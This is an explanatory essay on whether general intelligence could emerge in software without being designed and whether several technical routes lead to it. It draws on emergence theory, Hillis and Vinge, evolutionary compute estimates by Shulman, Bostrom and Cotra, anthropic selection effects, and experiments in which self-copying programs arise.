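# Can general intelligence emerge in software, and is there only one route to it?

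## What it would mean for general intelligence to emerge

General intelligence is the ability to learn and perform well across nearly the whole range of intellectual tasks that people do, including new ones. Software with that ability would be artificial general intelligence, or general AI. Most proposals for controlling it assume that a company or government sets out to build it and knows roughly how. Two claims put that assumption in doubt. The first is that general intelligence could arise in software that no one designed to have it, through simulated evolution, training, or the interaction of many limited programs. The second is that several distinct technical routes lead to general AI, so restricting one would not stop it.

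The claim that general intelligence could emerge unintentionally is logically separate from the claim that there is more than one route to it. General intelligence might take decades of deliberate work and still be reachable by five different methods, or it might arise by accident but only in one kind of software. The claims belong together because each describes a way that a ban on building general AI could fail. If the ability emerges by accident, nobody has knowingly broken the ban. A developer could also build general AI while complying with the ban, by using a method that its drafters did not know about and so did not cover.

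### Networks, training and operations

Most current AI programs are neural networks, which contain a great many simple units. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies them by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes a number on. A single unit does almost nothing, and what the network can do depends on the weights. Nobody sets these by hand. Instead, a training procedure repeatedly feeds the network examples, measures how far its output is from the desired output, and shifts every weight a little to reduce the error. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train to predict text. Given a passage, it produces probabilities for what comes next. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions, to reason and to act, for instance by running code.

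The size of a training run is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOPS, with a capital S, means operations per second and measures a machine's speed. A machine that runs at 10^15 FLOPS for 10^7 seconds, or nearly four months, performs 10^22 FLOP. One proposed legal restriction on AI, a compute cap, would limit the number of FLOP a developer may use to train one model.

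The definition of general intelligence given above is based on performance, but some researchers require more. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) distinguish capability from intelligence. They point out that a calculator has many capabilities but no intelligence, because it cannot adapt its method for one kind of problem to another, as physicists did when they extended the inverse-square law from gravity to electrostatics and acoustics. Intelligence in this sense means doing "more with less", and a machine might lack it even if it matched people on every known test by using a huge stock of separate skills. Performance is the better measure for deciding what to restrict, since a system's effects on the world depend on what it can do. But the objection does bear on the last words of the definition, "including new ones", because a stock of separate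 skills may not cover unfamiliar tasks.

### Weak and strong emergence

Emergence is the appearance in a whole system of properties or behaviour that no single part has and that nobody specified. A piece of gold is shiny, for example, though a single gold atom is not. The physicist Ross McKenzie, who gives this example, treats such novelty as the defining feature in *Emergence* (2025), a review that covers fields from physics to sociology. Writers have associated emergence with many other features, including unpredictability and sudden change, but he finds that nobody has established whether any of them is necessary or sufficient for novelty. Novelty alone would be too broad a definition. The philosopher David Chalmers remarks that filing cabinets and decks of cards also have properties that their parts lack. The definition therefore also requires that nobody specified the properties or behaviour.

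Philosophers use "emergence" for two different ideas, which Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls strong and weak. A phenomenon is strongly emergent when truths about it do not follow, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. It is weakly emergent when it is merely unexpected given the principles that govern the lower level. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, defines the weak idea more precisely for a system S made of parts, where a rule D fixes how the states of the parts change from one moment to the next. A large-scale state P of S is weakly emergent if P can be derived from D and the outside conditions, including the starting state, but only by simulation, which means applying D step by step to see whether P occurs.

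His main example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. It has a grid of cells, each alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive a moment before. A living cell dies if fewer than two or more than three of them were. Those are all the rules, and they contain nothing about motion. Yet one pattern of five living cells, the glider, passes through four phases and ends up one cell further along the diagonal, and then does it again. Another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, throws out debris and gliders in all directions. Will it grow for ever? Bedau knows of no way to find out except to let it run. (It does not: it settles down after 1,103 steps.)

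Chalmers thinks strong emergence has one clear case, consciousness, by which he means that being a certain system feels like something. Bedau considers a slightly different idea, that wholes can have causal powers beyond anything their parts contribute, and finds it "uncomfortably like magic" and of no use to science.

The claim that general intelligence can emerge in software requires only weak emergence, so it doesn't depend on how that dispute is settled. Every state of a running program follows from the code, the input and the previous state. A person with the code, the data and unlimited time could in principle derive everything the program does, including general intelligence if it is understood as performance. A reader who agrees with Chalmers about consciousness can therefore accept that general intelligence might emerge in a machine and leave open whether the machine would feel anything.

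Bedau also expects to find weak emergence in all complex systems, so knowing that general intelligence *could* be weakly emergent doesn't help us estimate how likely any particular system is to produce it. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* records an objection from Wilson (2013) and others that a definition based on what cannot be derived describes only the limits of knowledge, not the world. Bedau holds that even a calculator of superhuman speed would have to go through the simulation, so the limit is not a human one. The dispute matters little to an official who must decide whether to let a program run, because on either view, studying the code beforehand may fail to reveal what the program will be able to do.

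### Specified, trained, unplanned

Whether a result counts as emergent depends on how much the programmer leaves unspecified. Bedau's *Emergent Models of Supple Dynamics in Life and Mind* (1997) compares two ways of animating a group. In Bedau's account, programmers scripted the position of every ship in every frame of the space battles in *Star Wars*. Craig Reynolds instead gave each of his simulated birds three rules to follow. Each bird keeps a minimum distance from the birds nearby, matches their speed and direction, and steers toward their centre. The resulting flock splits when it meets a column and closes up again behind it, although no line of the program refers to a flock. Reynolds did want a flock, so a programmer can aim for a result without specifying it.

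Chalmers concludes that emergence is relative to a designer's goals, and his examples show three degrees of design. The first is a program in COBOL, an old language for business software. It calculates a payroll correctly because somebody wrote the payroll rules into it; as Chalmers puts it, "you only get out what you put in". This kind of competence is *specified*. His next example is a neural network, whose designers work only at the level of the units and hope that something more interesting will result. Competence is *trained* when people write only a goal and a search process that finds a way to meet it. The last example, which he takes from Douglas Hofstadter, is an operating system that becomes overloaded at around 35 users. The number 35 appears nowhere in the design, and nobody wanted it. A property that no one aims at is *unplanned*. Krakauer and colleagues give an example from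 nature, the electric charge that a quartz crystal produces under pressure, which was never a target of design, learning or selection.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, explains that developers of today's LLMs choose the network's basic architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, and that the mechanisms inside the model then form during training in ways the developers understand poorly. He quotes his colleague Chris Olah, who says such systems are "grown more than they are built". The comparison is apt as long as one remembers that developers want the competence, pay for it and test for it at every stage.

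Much disagreement about "emergent AI" comes from confusing trained emergence with unplanned emergence. The makers of LLMs cannot explain them, but they were looking for ability and spent heavily to find it, so it doesn't follow that general intelligence might appear by itself somewhere on the internet. Even if nobody builds advanced AI by accident, it doesn't follow that the builders know what they are building, for the reason Amodei gives. The difference matters in practice because a training run has an owner, a budget and a starting date, so a regulator can attach a rule to it even though there is no specification to inspect. An unplanned ability has none of these features.

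One system can fit both descriptions. A network trained to predict text, for example, may pick up a skill that nobody planned. Chalmers notes the same ambiguity in evolution, where intelligence looks like a by-product if the goal is to copy genes, but like the target if the goal is the organism's fitness. Which description fits an LLM depends on what its developers were aiming for. As they test for more kinds of skill, fewer skills remain that nobody was aiming for.

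### Networks that "wake up"

The best-known early list of routes covers planned and unplanned cases alike. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, presented it at a NASA symposium. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, was concerned with intelligence greater than human, a higher bar than general intelligence, and he named four ways in which it might come about:

- people may develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
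- large computer networks, together with their users, may "wake up" as superhumanly intelligent entities;
- the interfaces between computers and people may become so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent;
- biologists may find means of improving the human intellect directly.

Only the network route is fully unplanned, since people would have connected the machines for other reasons. Vinge expected surprises on the first route too. He imagined researchers protesting afterwards that all their earlier models had been "catatonic" and that they were "just tweaking some parameters". Those researchers would have been trying to build a mind but would not have foreseen when they would succeed.

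In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) revised his 1993 list, dropping biology as a separate entry and adding "Digital Gaia", a world with networked sensors and processors in nearly every object. He estimated that hundreds of thousands of researchers were working on the four routes, many without knowing they were part of the enterprise, and he counted the breadth of the list among the strongest arguments that one of the routes would succeed. (He had also held, in 1993, that competition would defeat any prohibition.) But having four routes makes success much more likely only if they can fail independently, and by Vinge's own account the first three routes of 1993 all depended on continued progress in computer hardware.

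He also gave no mechanism for the waking up. Five years earlier, in *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior; or, The Songs of Eden*, the computer designer W. Daniel Hillis (1988) had examined the underlying idea that enough simple parts, suitably connected, might begin to think. Hillis sees its appeal. Snowflakes and whirlpools come from simple rules of interaction between water molecules, and if intelligence came from randomly connected neurons in the same way, an engineer could build a mind without understanding one. But he rejects it as a plan because the concept of emergence does not show how to build such a network or explain why it would think. He suspects that part of its popularity comes from people who dislike mechanical explanations of the mind and find in it "a reassuring fog in which to hide the soul".

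This objection to the method shifts the burden of proof to those who expect a large random network to think, though it does not prove that one never could. Snowflakes form because the rules of molecular interaction happen to favour them, and nobody has identified a reason why the rules by which computers exchange data should favour thought.

### How far a little understanding goes

Hillis does not conclude that engineers must fully understand intelligence before they can build it. He gives two examples of how much they can do with only a partial understanding.

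The first is fluid flow. Physicists have long had the equations for it but can solve them only in simple cases. On a highly parallel computer, they can simulate a vast number of colliding particles, which need not resemble real molecules. In the version Hillis describes, every particle has the same mass, moves at the same speed along the lines of a hexagonal grid, and bounces off others like a billiard ball. The model keeps the number of particles and the total energy constant but ignores nearly everything else about real molecules. It still produces smooth flow, trails of vortices and turbulence. Hillis adds the qualification that the people who built the model knew a great deal about fluids and used that knowledge to choose which features to keep.

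Hillis's other example, breeding programs that sort numbers, needed less knowledge. Each simulated individual's genetic material encoded a sequence of comparisons and exchanges. Individuals that sorted more accurately and efficiently were more likely to survive, and survivors produced offspring by mixing their genetic material, with occasional random mutations. After tens of thousands of generations, a population of hundreds of thousands contained very efficient sorting programs. Although Hillis had written the simulation, he could not explain in detail how the programs had come about or how they worked. He says that if the simulation had failed, he would have had very little idea how to fix it.

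Hillis trained these sorting programs, in the sense that he chose the goal, wrote the test of fitness and ran the search. The experiment therefore supports the claim that people can obtain a competence they do not understand, but not the claim that competence appears where nobody is looking for it. Sorting is also far from general intelligence. It is easy to select for because a program can instantly check whether a list is in order, but no test as fast and clear exists for good performance across nearly all intellectual tasks.

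Hillis also used human memory to estimate how large an emergent intelligence would have to be. Experiments with random syllables suggested that people can memorise at most about one "chunk" per second, which he took to be less than 100 bits. Somebody who learned at that rate for sixteen hours a day and forgot nothing would know fewer than 50 billion bits by age twenty. Actual rates seemed to be a few bits per second at most. Hillis settled on 10^9 bits, plus or minus two orders of magnitude, which he found encouraging as a would-be builder but distressing as a human being. That is about 125 megabytes, with a range from roughly one megabyte to twelve gigabytes.

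He made a similar guess about speed. Knowledge stored at 10 percent efficiency would fill 10^10 bits, and he supposed that a mind must consult large fractions of it several times a second, or about 10^11 bits per second. Conventional computers of the time processed between 10^6 and 10^8 bits per second, but the Connection Machine, a 65,536-processor computer that Hillis had designed, already reached about 10^11.

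If both figures were right, hardware for a humanlike mind existed in 1988, but nobody knew how to use it. The figures may well be too low. Hillis assumed that people do not store images in full, and he admitted that the estimate would have to rise a good deal if they did. Experts still disagreed widely in 1992. Vinge reports that at a workshop held that year by Thinking Machines, the company Hillis had co-founded, one minority put the largest computers within a factor of a thousand of the human brain, while another thought they might fall short by a factor of ten billion. LLMs are far larger than Hillis's estimate. Krakauer and colleagues mention one with 175 billion parameters, or weights. At 16 bits each, these take up 2.8 × 10^12 bits, about 28 times the top of his range. The comparison is loose, because Hillis was counting what one person knows in the most compact possible form, while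 an LLM holds traces of the writing of millions of people in a form that nobody has compacted.

### Knowledge from outside

Hillis's most interesting guess is about where the content of an artificial mind would come from. He introduces it with a parable, which he asks readers to take as a story, not a theory. In it, apes living some two and a half million years ago liked to imitate sounds. They repeated the catchier sequences of sound, which he calls songs, more often, so the songs competed and changed by a kind of evolution. The songs were useless to the apes at first, but some became tied to particular situations, such as finding food, and an ape that listened could learn something from them. Apes with a better memory for songs then did better, and songs that carried information spread further. In the story, human intelligence combines a brain that can host songs with a body of songs that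 grew into knowledge, customs and ways of thinking.

Hillis guesses that an emergent machine would supply only the ape, a substrate on which intelligence might grow. People would then have to "inoculate" it with human knowledge, much as one teaches a child. He describes the result as "a human intelligence sustained within an artificial mind" and warns that it would be open to bad ideas as well as good ones.

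Training on human text comes very close to this. An LLM gets its knowledge from what people have written, including their errors and prejudices. But Hillis pictured a working substrate that existed before the lessons began, whereas an LLM starts with random weights, and training on text both shapes its internal machinery and fills it with content. Hillis was right about the source of the knowledge, but he seems to have underestimated how much of the substrate the same source could provide.

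Krakauer and colleagues distinguish two kinds of emergence. In "knowledge-out" emergence, complex behaviour comes from simple parts under simple rules, as with snowflakes. In "knowledge-in" emergence, it comes from parts that have absorbed a complex environment, as with brains, economies and LLMs. The more the environment already contains, the less there is for emergence to explain. If human language holds a nearly complete description of the world, a network that reproduces human competence may have copied that description into its weights. Krakauer and colleagues conclude that LLMs show emergent capability at best, and that emergent intelligence in them is unproven. Higher test scores alone would not meet their standard, which is that the network has formed its own compact internal concepts and works with them.

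The need for inoculation is a real obstacle to general intelligence emerging unplanned. A network of machines that nobody is teaching would need some other way to take in what people know and turn it into skill. The internet stores the text, but the network would still have to learn from it, and developers now bring about that learning deliberately and at great expense.

### What an explanation would have to supply

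In *The Futility of Emergence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) objects to the noun "emergence". He argues that, taken literally, it fits everything larger than a quark, so we learn nothing about intelligence by calling it emergent and can make no new predictions. He suggests testing a sentence by deleting the word "emergent" or replacing it with "magic", then seeing whether the meaning has changed. He accepts saying that X "emerges from" Y if Y is a specific model with moving parts, as when chemistry arises from interactions between atoms according to quantum electrodynamics.

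Critics on LessWrong, the discussion site associated with Yudkowsky, think his criticism of emergence went too far. *Reply to The Futility of Emergence* argues that calling consciousness "an emergent phenomenon" conveys more than calling it "a phenomenon", because it means that consciousness arises from the interaction of simpler things that lack it. *Is Emergence Magic?* accuses Yudkowsky of attacking weak versions of the idea and ignoring its best defenders. It also recounts an exchange in which a reader offered him superconductivity and ferromagnetism as perfect examples of emergence. Yudkowsky agreed, but said the problem was that non-superconductivity and non-ferromagnetism were perfect examples too.

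The critics have a point that calling an ability emergent gives little information. It means that no single part of the system has the ability and that nobody wrote it in. Both claims could be false, but they only rule things out, so they don't tell an engineer what to build or a regulator what to watch. Hillis made this complaint nineteen years before Yudkowsky did.

There is a better account of a much simpler ability. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network that stores patterns and can recover a whole pattern from a damaged copy, which no single unit can do. As McKenzie explains, each unit is either firing or silent, and the stored patterns determine the strength of the connection between each pair of units. Physicists have since calculated that such a network can hold about 0.14 patterns per unit, so a network of 1,000 units can recall about 140 patterns. Beyond that limit,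 its output no longer bears any relation to what it stored. The theory therefore specifies the parts, how they interact and how they are adjusted, and it gives a limit that anyone can test by building the network.

No one has such a theory for general intelligence. Researchers can name the parts of a system they train and the process that adjusts them, but they cannot derive in advance which abilities will result. For a computer network that wakes up, there is not even a process of adjustment to name. That leaves precedent as the only support. When Hillis looked for an emergent system that had produced intelligence, he found only biological ones, and these are still the only undisputed cases.

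## What evolution shows about intelligence without a designer

The best biological precedent for general AI is the human brain, which natural selection produced without a designer or plan. Several writers conclude from this that people can build general AI fairly soon. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared the case to flight, since birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it. Chalmers reasoned that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, and that if evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

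The engineers might copy evolution's method, or they might take its success only as a sign that the problem is manageable. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) separates these ideas into two arguments because each needs different evidence.

### Two arguments from one precedent

Their argument from problem difficulty has four premises:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
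2. If evolution produced human intelligence, then producing it is not hard for evolutionary processes.
3. If it is not hard for evolutionary processes, then producing human-level AI is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before long.

"Not hard" here means that a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and that most planets with life end up with human-level intelligence. In the hard case, workable designs are rare, no smooth path leads to them, and evolution finds one on perhaps one in 10^1000 planets with life.

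The argument from evolutionary algorithms keeps premises 1 and 2 but replaces the other two with a claim about hardware. Genetic algorithms breed programs by selection and mutation, the method Hillis used for his sorting programs. If computers soon become fast enough to repeat all the relevant selection in our ancestry within a human timescale, genetic algorithms should be able to produce what evolution produced.

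Premise 3 assumes a lot. In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman lists fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as things that are hard for evolution but fairly easy for a modern civilisation. People have theories, plans and foresight, while evolution has only large populations and a great deal of time, so a problem evolution has solved should be no harder for engineers than it was for evolution. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that this confidence in engineers has to come from something other than evolution. Anyone with enough of it doesn't need the argument, since they would expect engineers to solve even problems that blind evolution could not. Shulman and Bostrom were writing before anyone had trained a large language model, and what engineers have built since then is more direct evidence for premise 3 than anything in the history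 of life.

### How much computation evolution used

The argument from evolutionary algorithms depends on how much of evolution's selection engineers would have to repeat, which can at least be estimated. Shulman and Bostrom start their estimate with nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old, so they leave out most of the history of life. Engineers can run computers on electricity, so they don't have to reinvent the chemistry by which cells obtain energy, and much of the selection that ever took place may have gone into that chemistry.

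In a genetic algorithm, testing the candidates usually takes more computation than anything else, and testing a candidate for intelligence plausibly means simulating its brain. Shulman and Bostrom therefore count neurons. The world holds about 10^19 insects. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10^5, there would be 10^24 insect neurons, and allowing a further factor of ten for all other animals brings the total to 10^25. Humans add little to this, since before agriculture there were fewer than 10^7 of them, with under 10^11 neurons each, or fewer than 10^18 neurons in all.

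The number of operations per second needed to simulate one neuron in real time depends on how detailed the simulation is. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the computer must also run 10^9 times faster than life did. Simulating 10^25 neurons at that speed takes 10^25 × 10^9 times as many operations per second as simulating one neuron in real time. Multiplying this rate by the 3 × 10^7 seconds in a year gives the total number of operations.

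| Model of the neuron | FLOPS per neuron | Speed needed (FLOPS) | Total for the run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Electrically realistic (Hodgkin-Huxley) | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Neuron divided into many compartments | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

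Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOPS. The upper end follows from their inputs, but the lower end appears to be a mistake. Their least demanding model uses 1 FLOPS per neuron, which gives 10^34. Reaching 10^31 would require a model that uses only one operation per neuron every thousand seconds, and they mention no such model.

The correction helps their case. They compared the range with the fastest supercomputer of the time, the Japanese K computer, which ran at 10^16 FLOPS, and assumed that computers become ten times faster every 6.7 years. At that rate, computers would reach just under 10^31 FLOPS in a century, so their claim that a century of progress would not close the gap is only barely true with the printed figure. With 10^34 as the lower end, closing the gap would take about 120 years.

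Eight years later, Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated the computation needed to train "transformative" AI, AI that could change the whole economy. One of her six approaches uses evolution. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes the passage. Cotra supposes that the average ancestor had the brain of a nematode, a tiny worm, and that 10^21 of them were alive at any moment. Together they would have performed about 10^25 FLOP per second for roughly a billion years, or about 10^41 FLOP in all. Her estimate nearly matches the lowest one in the table. Both come to 10^25 operations per second, but Cotra assumes 10^21 worms at 10^4 FLOPS each, while Shulman and Bostrom assume 10^25 neurons at 1 FLOPS each.

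No training run has come close to Cotra's figure. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computation in AI, estimated in 2025 that training the model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, one of the largest published estimates for a training run. Cotra's figure is 200 trillion times larger. Newer models may have used more, but even after a hundredfold increase, Cotra's figure would be two trillion times larger. Cotra put more weight on estimates based on neural networks with roughly the brain's computing power. The medians of those estimates range from 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP.

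### What an engineer could leave out

Natural selection is a wasteful way to obtain intelligence, and Shulman and Bostrom list several kinds of waste that a programmer could avoid:

- Selection rewards survival and offspring. Intelligence often costs more than it brings in, because a larger brain burns more energy and takes longer to mature.
- In a very dangerous environment, animals die before their ability to learn has paid off.
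- A species can get stuck with a design that no small change improves. An engineer would notice this, and could set a series of tests that get harder gradually.
- Much selection goes to unrelated traits, as in the endless contest between immune systems and parasites.
- Mutations that have always been fatal keep occurring, and evolution makes no use of the fact that similar mutations tend to have similar effects.

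Nobody knows how much computation an engineer could save in this way. Shulman and Bostrom wrote that, for all they knew, it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). A saving of 25 orders would bring even the highest figure in the table down to about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, slightly below the figure for Grok 4, while a saving of 5 would leave the lowest at 3 × 10^36, still six billion times the Grok 4 figure. Shulman and Bostrom doubted that the savings would be large enough for the argument to succeed.

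The table also covers only nervous systems. Sempere objects that Cotra's estimate omits the computation needed to simulate the creatures' environment. One commenter on *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* replied that the creatures might play fairly simple games for an enormously long time instead of living in a detailed physical world. Shulman and Bostrom take a similar view. They accept that a simulation accurate down to the smallest particles would need an infeasible amount of computation, but they think an artificial environment that rewards abstract reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature. Robots in the real world would not need a simulated environment, but they could not evolve faster than real time and might need millions of years.

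### The luck that observers cannot see

The totals above assume that simulating one Earth is enough. If intelligence needed extraordinary luck to evolve, a programmer would have to simulate vast numbers of planets to get it reliably. This is one way evolution's record could fail as an upper limit, and *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* argues that Cotra's limit may be far too low.

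The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth doesn't show that it was likely to evolve. Shulman explains why by comparing intelligence with sonar, which some animals use to find their way. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would not expect to find it on Earth, so finding it is evidence that it is fairly easy to evolve. But any creature that wonders about intelligence lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, and this would be true even if only one in 10^1000 planets with life ever produced it. The resulting bias in our evidence is called an observation selection effect.

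Researchers disagree about how to correct for it. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main proposals with an imaginary coin toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You know all this, you cannot see the other rooms, and you discover that you are in one of the first ten. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

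According to the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class, the set of observers you count yourself among. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. You were certain to be in one of the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a 10 in 1,000 chance if it landed tails. A room number in the first ten therefore makes heads 100 times as likely as tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101.

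The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that, since you exist, you should favour hypotheses on which many observers exist. Tails creates 100 times as many people, so before you see your room number, tails is 100 times as likely as heads. The low number then favours heads by the same factor, so the two effects cancel and heads has a probability of one half.

The choice between these rules greatly affects the evolutionary argument. Under SSA, with all evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, our existence is no evidence about whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve, because in both cases every member of the class comes from a planet where it evolved. Under SIA, our existence is overwhelming evidence that it is easy. If intelligence is easy to evolve, there are 10^1000 times as many planets with observers like us, so the odds in favour of "easy" go up by that factor. Shulman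 and Bostrom calculate that a believer in SIA who had found evidence making "hard" a trillion trillion times more likely should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not hard to evolve.

SIA favours hypotheses on which more observers have our evidence. We see that Earth took 4.5 billion years to produce us, and we see no aliens. Fewer civilisations would have this evidence if intelligence arose everywhere and early, so SIA does not favour the easiest evolution imaginable. Under SIA, intelligence could be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, though nowhere near as rare as one planet in 10^1000.

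SIA also has consequences that many people find hard to accept. For example, anyone who gives the slightest initial probability to a world with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it. Shulman and Bostrom do not settle the dispute, but they note that SIA supports a strong factual conclusion with almost no empirical evidence, and that anyone who dislikes this has to examine what the biological record shows under SSA.

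### Octopuses, crows and elephants

The selection effect guarantees that we will find intelligence, and everything it required, somewhere in our own ancestry, but not that we will find anything similar in other branches of life. Similar traits that evolved separately in those branches, through what biologists call convergent evolution, are therefore evidence in the same way as sonar.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since evolved large central nervous systems, memory, visual communication and tool use. The ancestors of crows and ravens split from ours about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty, with no training, bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose ancestors split from ours about 100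 million years ago, use tools, have a sense of number and recognise themselves in mirrors. Complex learning thus evolved several times from a wormlike ancestor, so this development probably didn't require extraordinary luck.

But all these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and nervous systems of that kind evolved only once. The ancestor may also have had some less visible advantage that every clever brain depends on. Eyes, for example, evolved separately in many animals, but all of them use opsins, a family of proteins that the common ancestor already had. An octopus brain might also be a dead end, like a chess program that plays better than any human but is no use as a starting point for general AI.

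The largest gap is between these animals and people, since no other branch has reached human-level intelligence. This is weaker evidence than it seems that such intelligence is hard to evolve, because people have driven many species extinct, including all the other hominids, and have taken over the role of dominant tool-user. If the first intelligent species usually blocks the next, most civilisations will be alone on their planet however easily intelligence evolves.

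The physicist Brandon Carter drew separate evidence from timing. He observed that the time intelligence took to appear on Earth is close to the total time the planet stays habitable. There is no obvious reason why the typical time for intelligence to evolve should match the lifetime of a star. If the typical time were much shorter, we would expect to have appeared early in the Earth's habitable period. Carter concluded that it is probably much longer, so most Earth-like planets never produce intelligence.

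The same dates also limit how many unlikely steps evolution can have needed. Suppose it had to complete *n* hard steps in order, each of which would normally take longer than the planet's whole habitable life. On the planets that succeed, the chance of finishing within a fraction *f* of the habitable period is *f*^n. The Earth has perhaps 1.1 billion habitable years left out of 5.5 billion, so we arrived about 80 percent of the way through. The chance of arriving this early is 0.8^7, or 21 percent, for seven hard steps, a figure that Shulman and Bostrom take from the economist Robin Hanson. For twenty steps it would be about 1 percent. So there were probably only a few hard steps, and Shulman thinks there has been at most one since the first primates. We cannot tell from the dates how hard each step was, just as someone who hears only from people who picked a lock within an hour cannot tell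 whether it takes an hour on average or a million years.

Under SSA, the evidence gives moderate support to the premise that intelligence is not hard to evolve, at least once nervous systems exist. The implications for software depend on which part of our history was improbable. It would not matter to engineers if the origin of cells or the layout of the Solar System was improbable, but it would matter a great deal if the design of the neuron was, because their simplified neurons might lack whatever made it work.

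### Evolution inside a computer

Around 1990, Thomas Ray tried running open-ended evolution, with no fixed goal or score, on a computer in a system called Tierra. As *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) describes it, he wrote a program that copied itself, placed it in a simulated computer, and let its descendants mutate and compete for processor time and memory. The descendants diversified, and without anyone planning it, some became parasites that depended on other programs to reproduce.

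Avida works in a similar way and also starts from a hand-written ancestor, but it rewards programs that perform extra calculations with more running time, so it is partly steered. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) describes Tierra's dynamics as "limited but interesting". It also discusses Coreworld, an older system in which simple two-instruction copiers often took over, while a more complex hand-written copier died out through copying errors. A short, robust program can do better than a sophisticated one when only being copied counts.

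Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tested whether self-copying programs could arise without a self-copying ancestor. They used BFF, a variant of a minimal programming language, in which a program can overwrite itself and its neighbour. Each run began with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes, and only 10 of the 256 possible byte values were instructions. In each round, or epoch, the computer paired the programs at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result and split it again. The researchers did not score the programs. They detected takeovers by measuring how far they could compress the whole collection, since a collection full of copies compresses well. In 40 percent of runs, self-copying programs took over within 16,000 epochs.

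The team then investigated where the copiers came from. When they stopped after 128 epochs, a takeover had happened in only 3 of 1,000 runs, so the copiers were rarely present at the start. When they switched off random mutation and fixed the order of pairing, a takeover still happened in about half the runs. They concluded that self-copiers arose mostly because programs modified themselves and one another, not by chance alone.

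A follow-up has undercut that conclusion. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), a team that includes two of the 2024 authors, built a detector that recognises a self-copying program directly, before it has spread. BFF produced its first self-copier after 5 million programs on average, while drawing complete programs at random took 29 million. But when the researchers chose an instruction for half of the bytes, random drawing needed only 450,000 programs. When they also made the byte 64 more common, which helps a copier find the matching position in its partner, it needed 94,000, about a fiftieth of BFF's total. They report a factor of 25, which fits if one counts interactions, each of which yields two programs. Interaction still matters for spreading, because a copier cannot take over unless it can write on other programs. But it was no better at finding a copier than random drawing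 adjusted by people who knew what a copier needs.

The choice of programming language also mattered. In a version of Forth that allows a one-byte self-copier, copiers took over nearly every run within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, the shortest copier that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write was 60 bytes long. They designed a variant that allows a 25-byte copier, but even there the collection remained random after billions of executions. A copier planted by hand quickly took over in both SUBLEQ and the variant. A particular 25-byte string turns up by chance about once in 10^60 tries. Many other strings would presumably work too, so the real odds are better, but they were evidently still too low for a copier to appear in these runs.

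These are the clearest examples so far of a useful ability appearing in software with no score to guide it, although the experimenters were hoping for it and picked most of the languages accordingly. Self-copying is also an unusual ability, because it makes a program common without anyone selecting it. Skill at reasoning spreads only where it helps a program get copied, and nothing in these collections of programs rewards it. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) points out that the interpreter, which determines what each byte does, stays fixed, so the programs cannot change the rules they run under. Better copiers did replace earlier ones in some runs. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues list two open questions: how much complexity such a system can reach, and whether anyone can guide it toward more complex functions.

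### Automating the designer

Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, proposes using evolution as an example without repeating its history. In the usual approach, which he calls "manual," researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one by one and then have to fit them together. His alternative is an AI-generating algorithm that would learn as much as possible for itself. It would have to automatically find good network architectures, find good learning algorithms, and invent the environments in which to learn. He supports this with the history of the field. In computer vision, for example, researchers first wrote whole systems by hand, then wrote only the visual features by hand and let the program learn how to use them. From about 2012 they let it learn everything, with better results.

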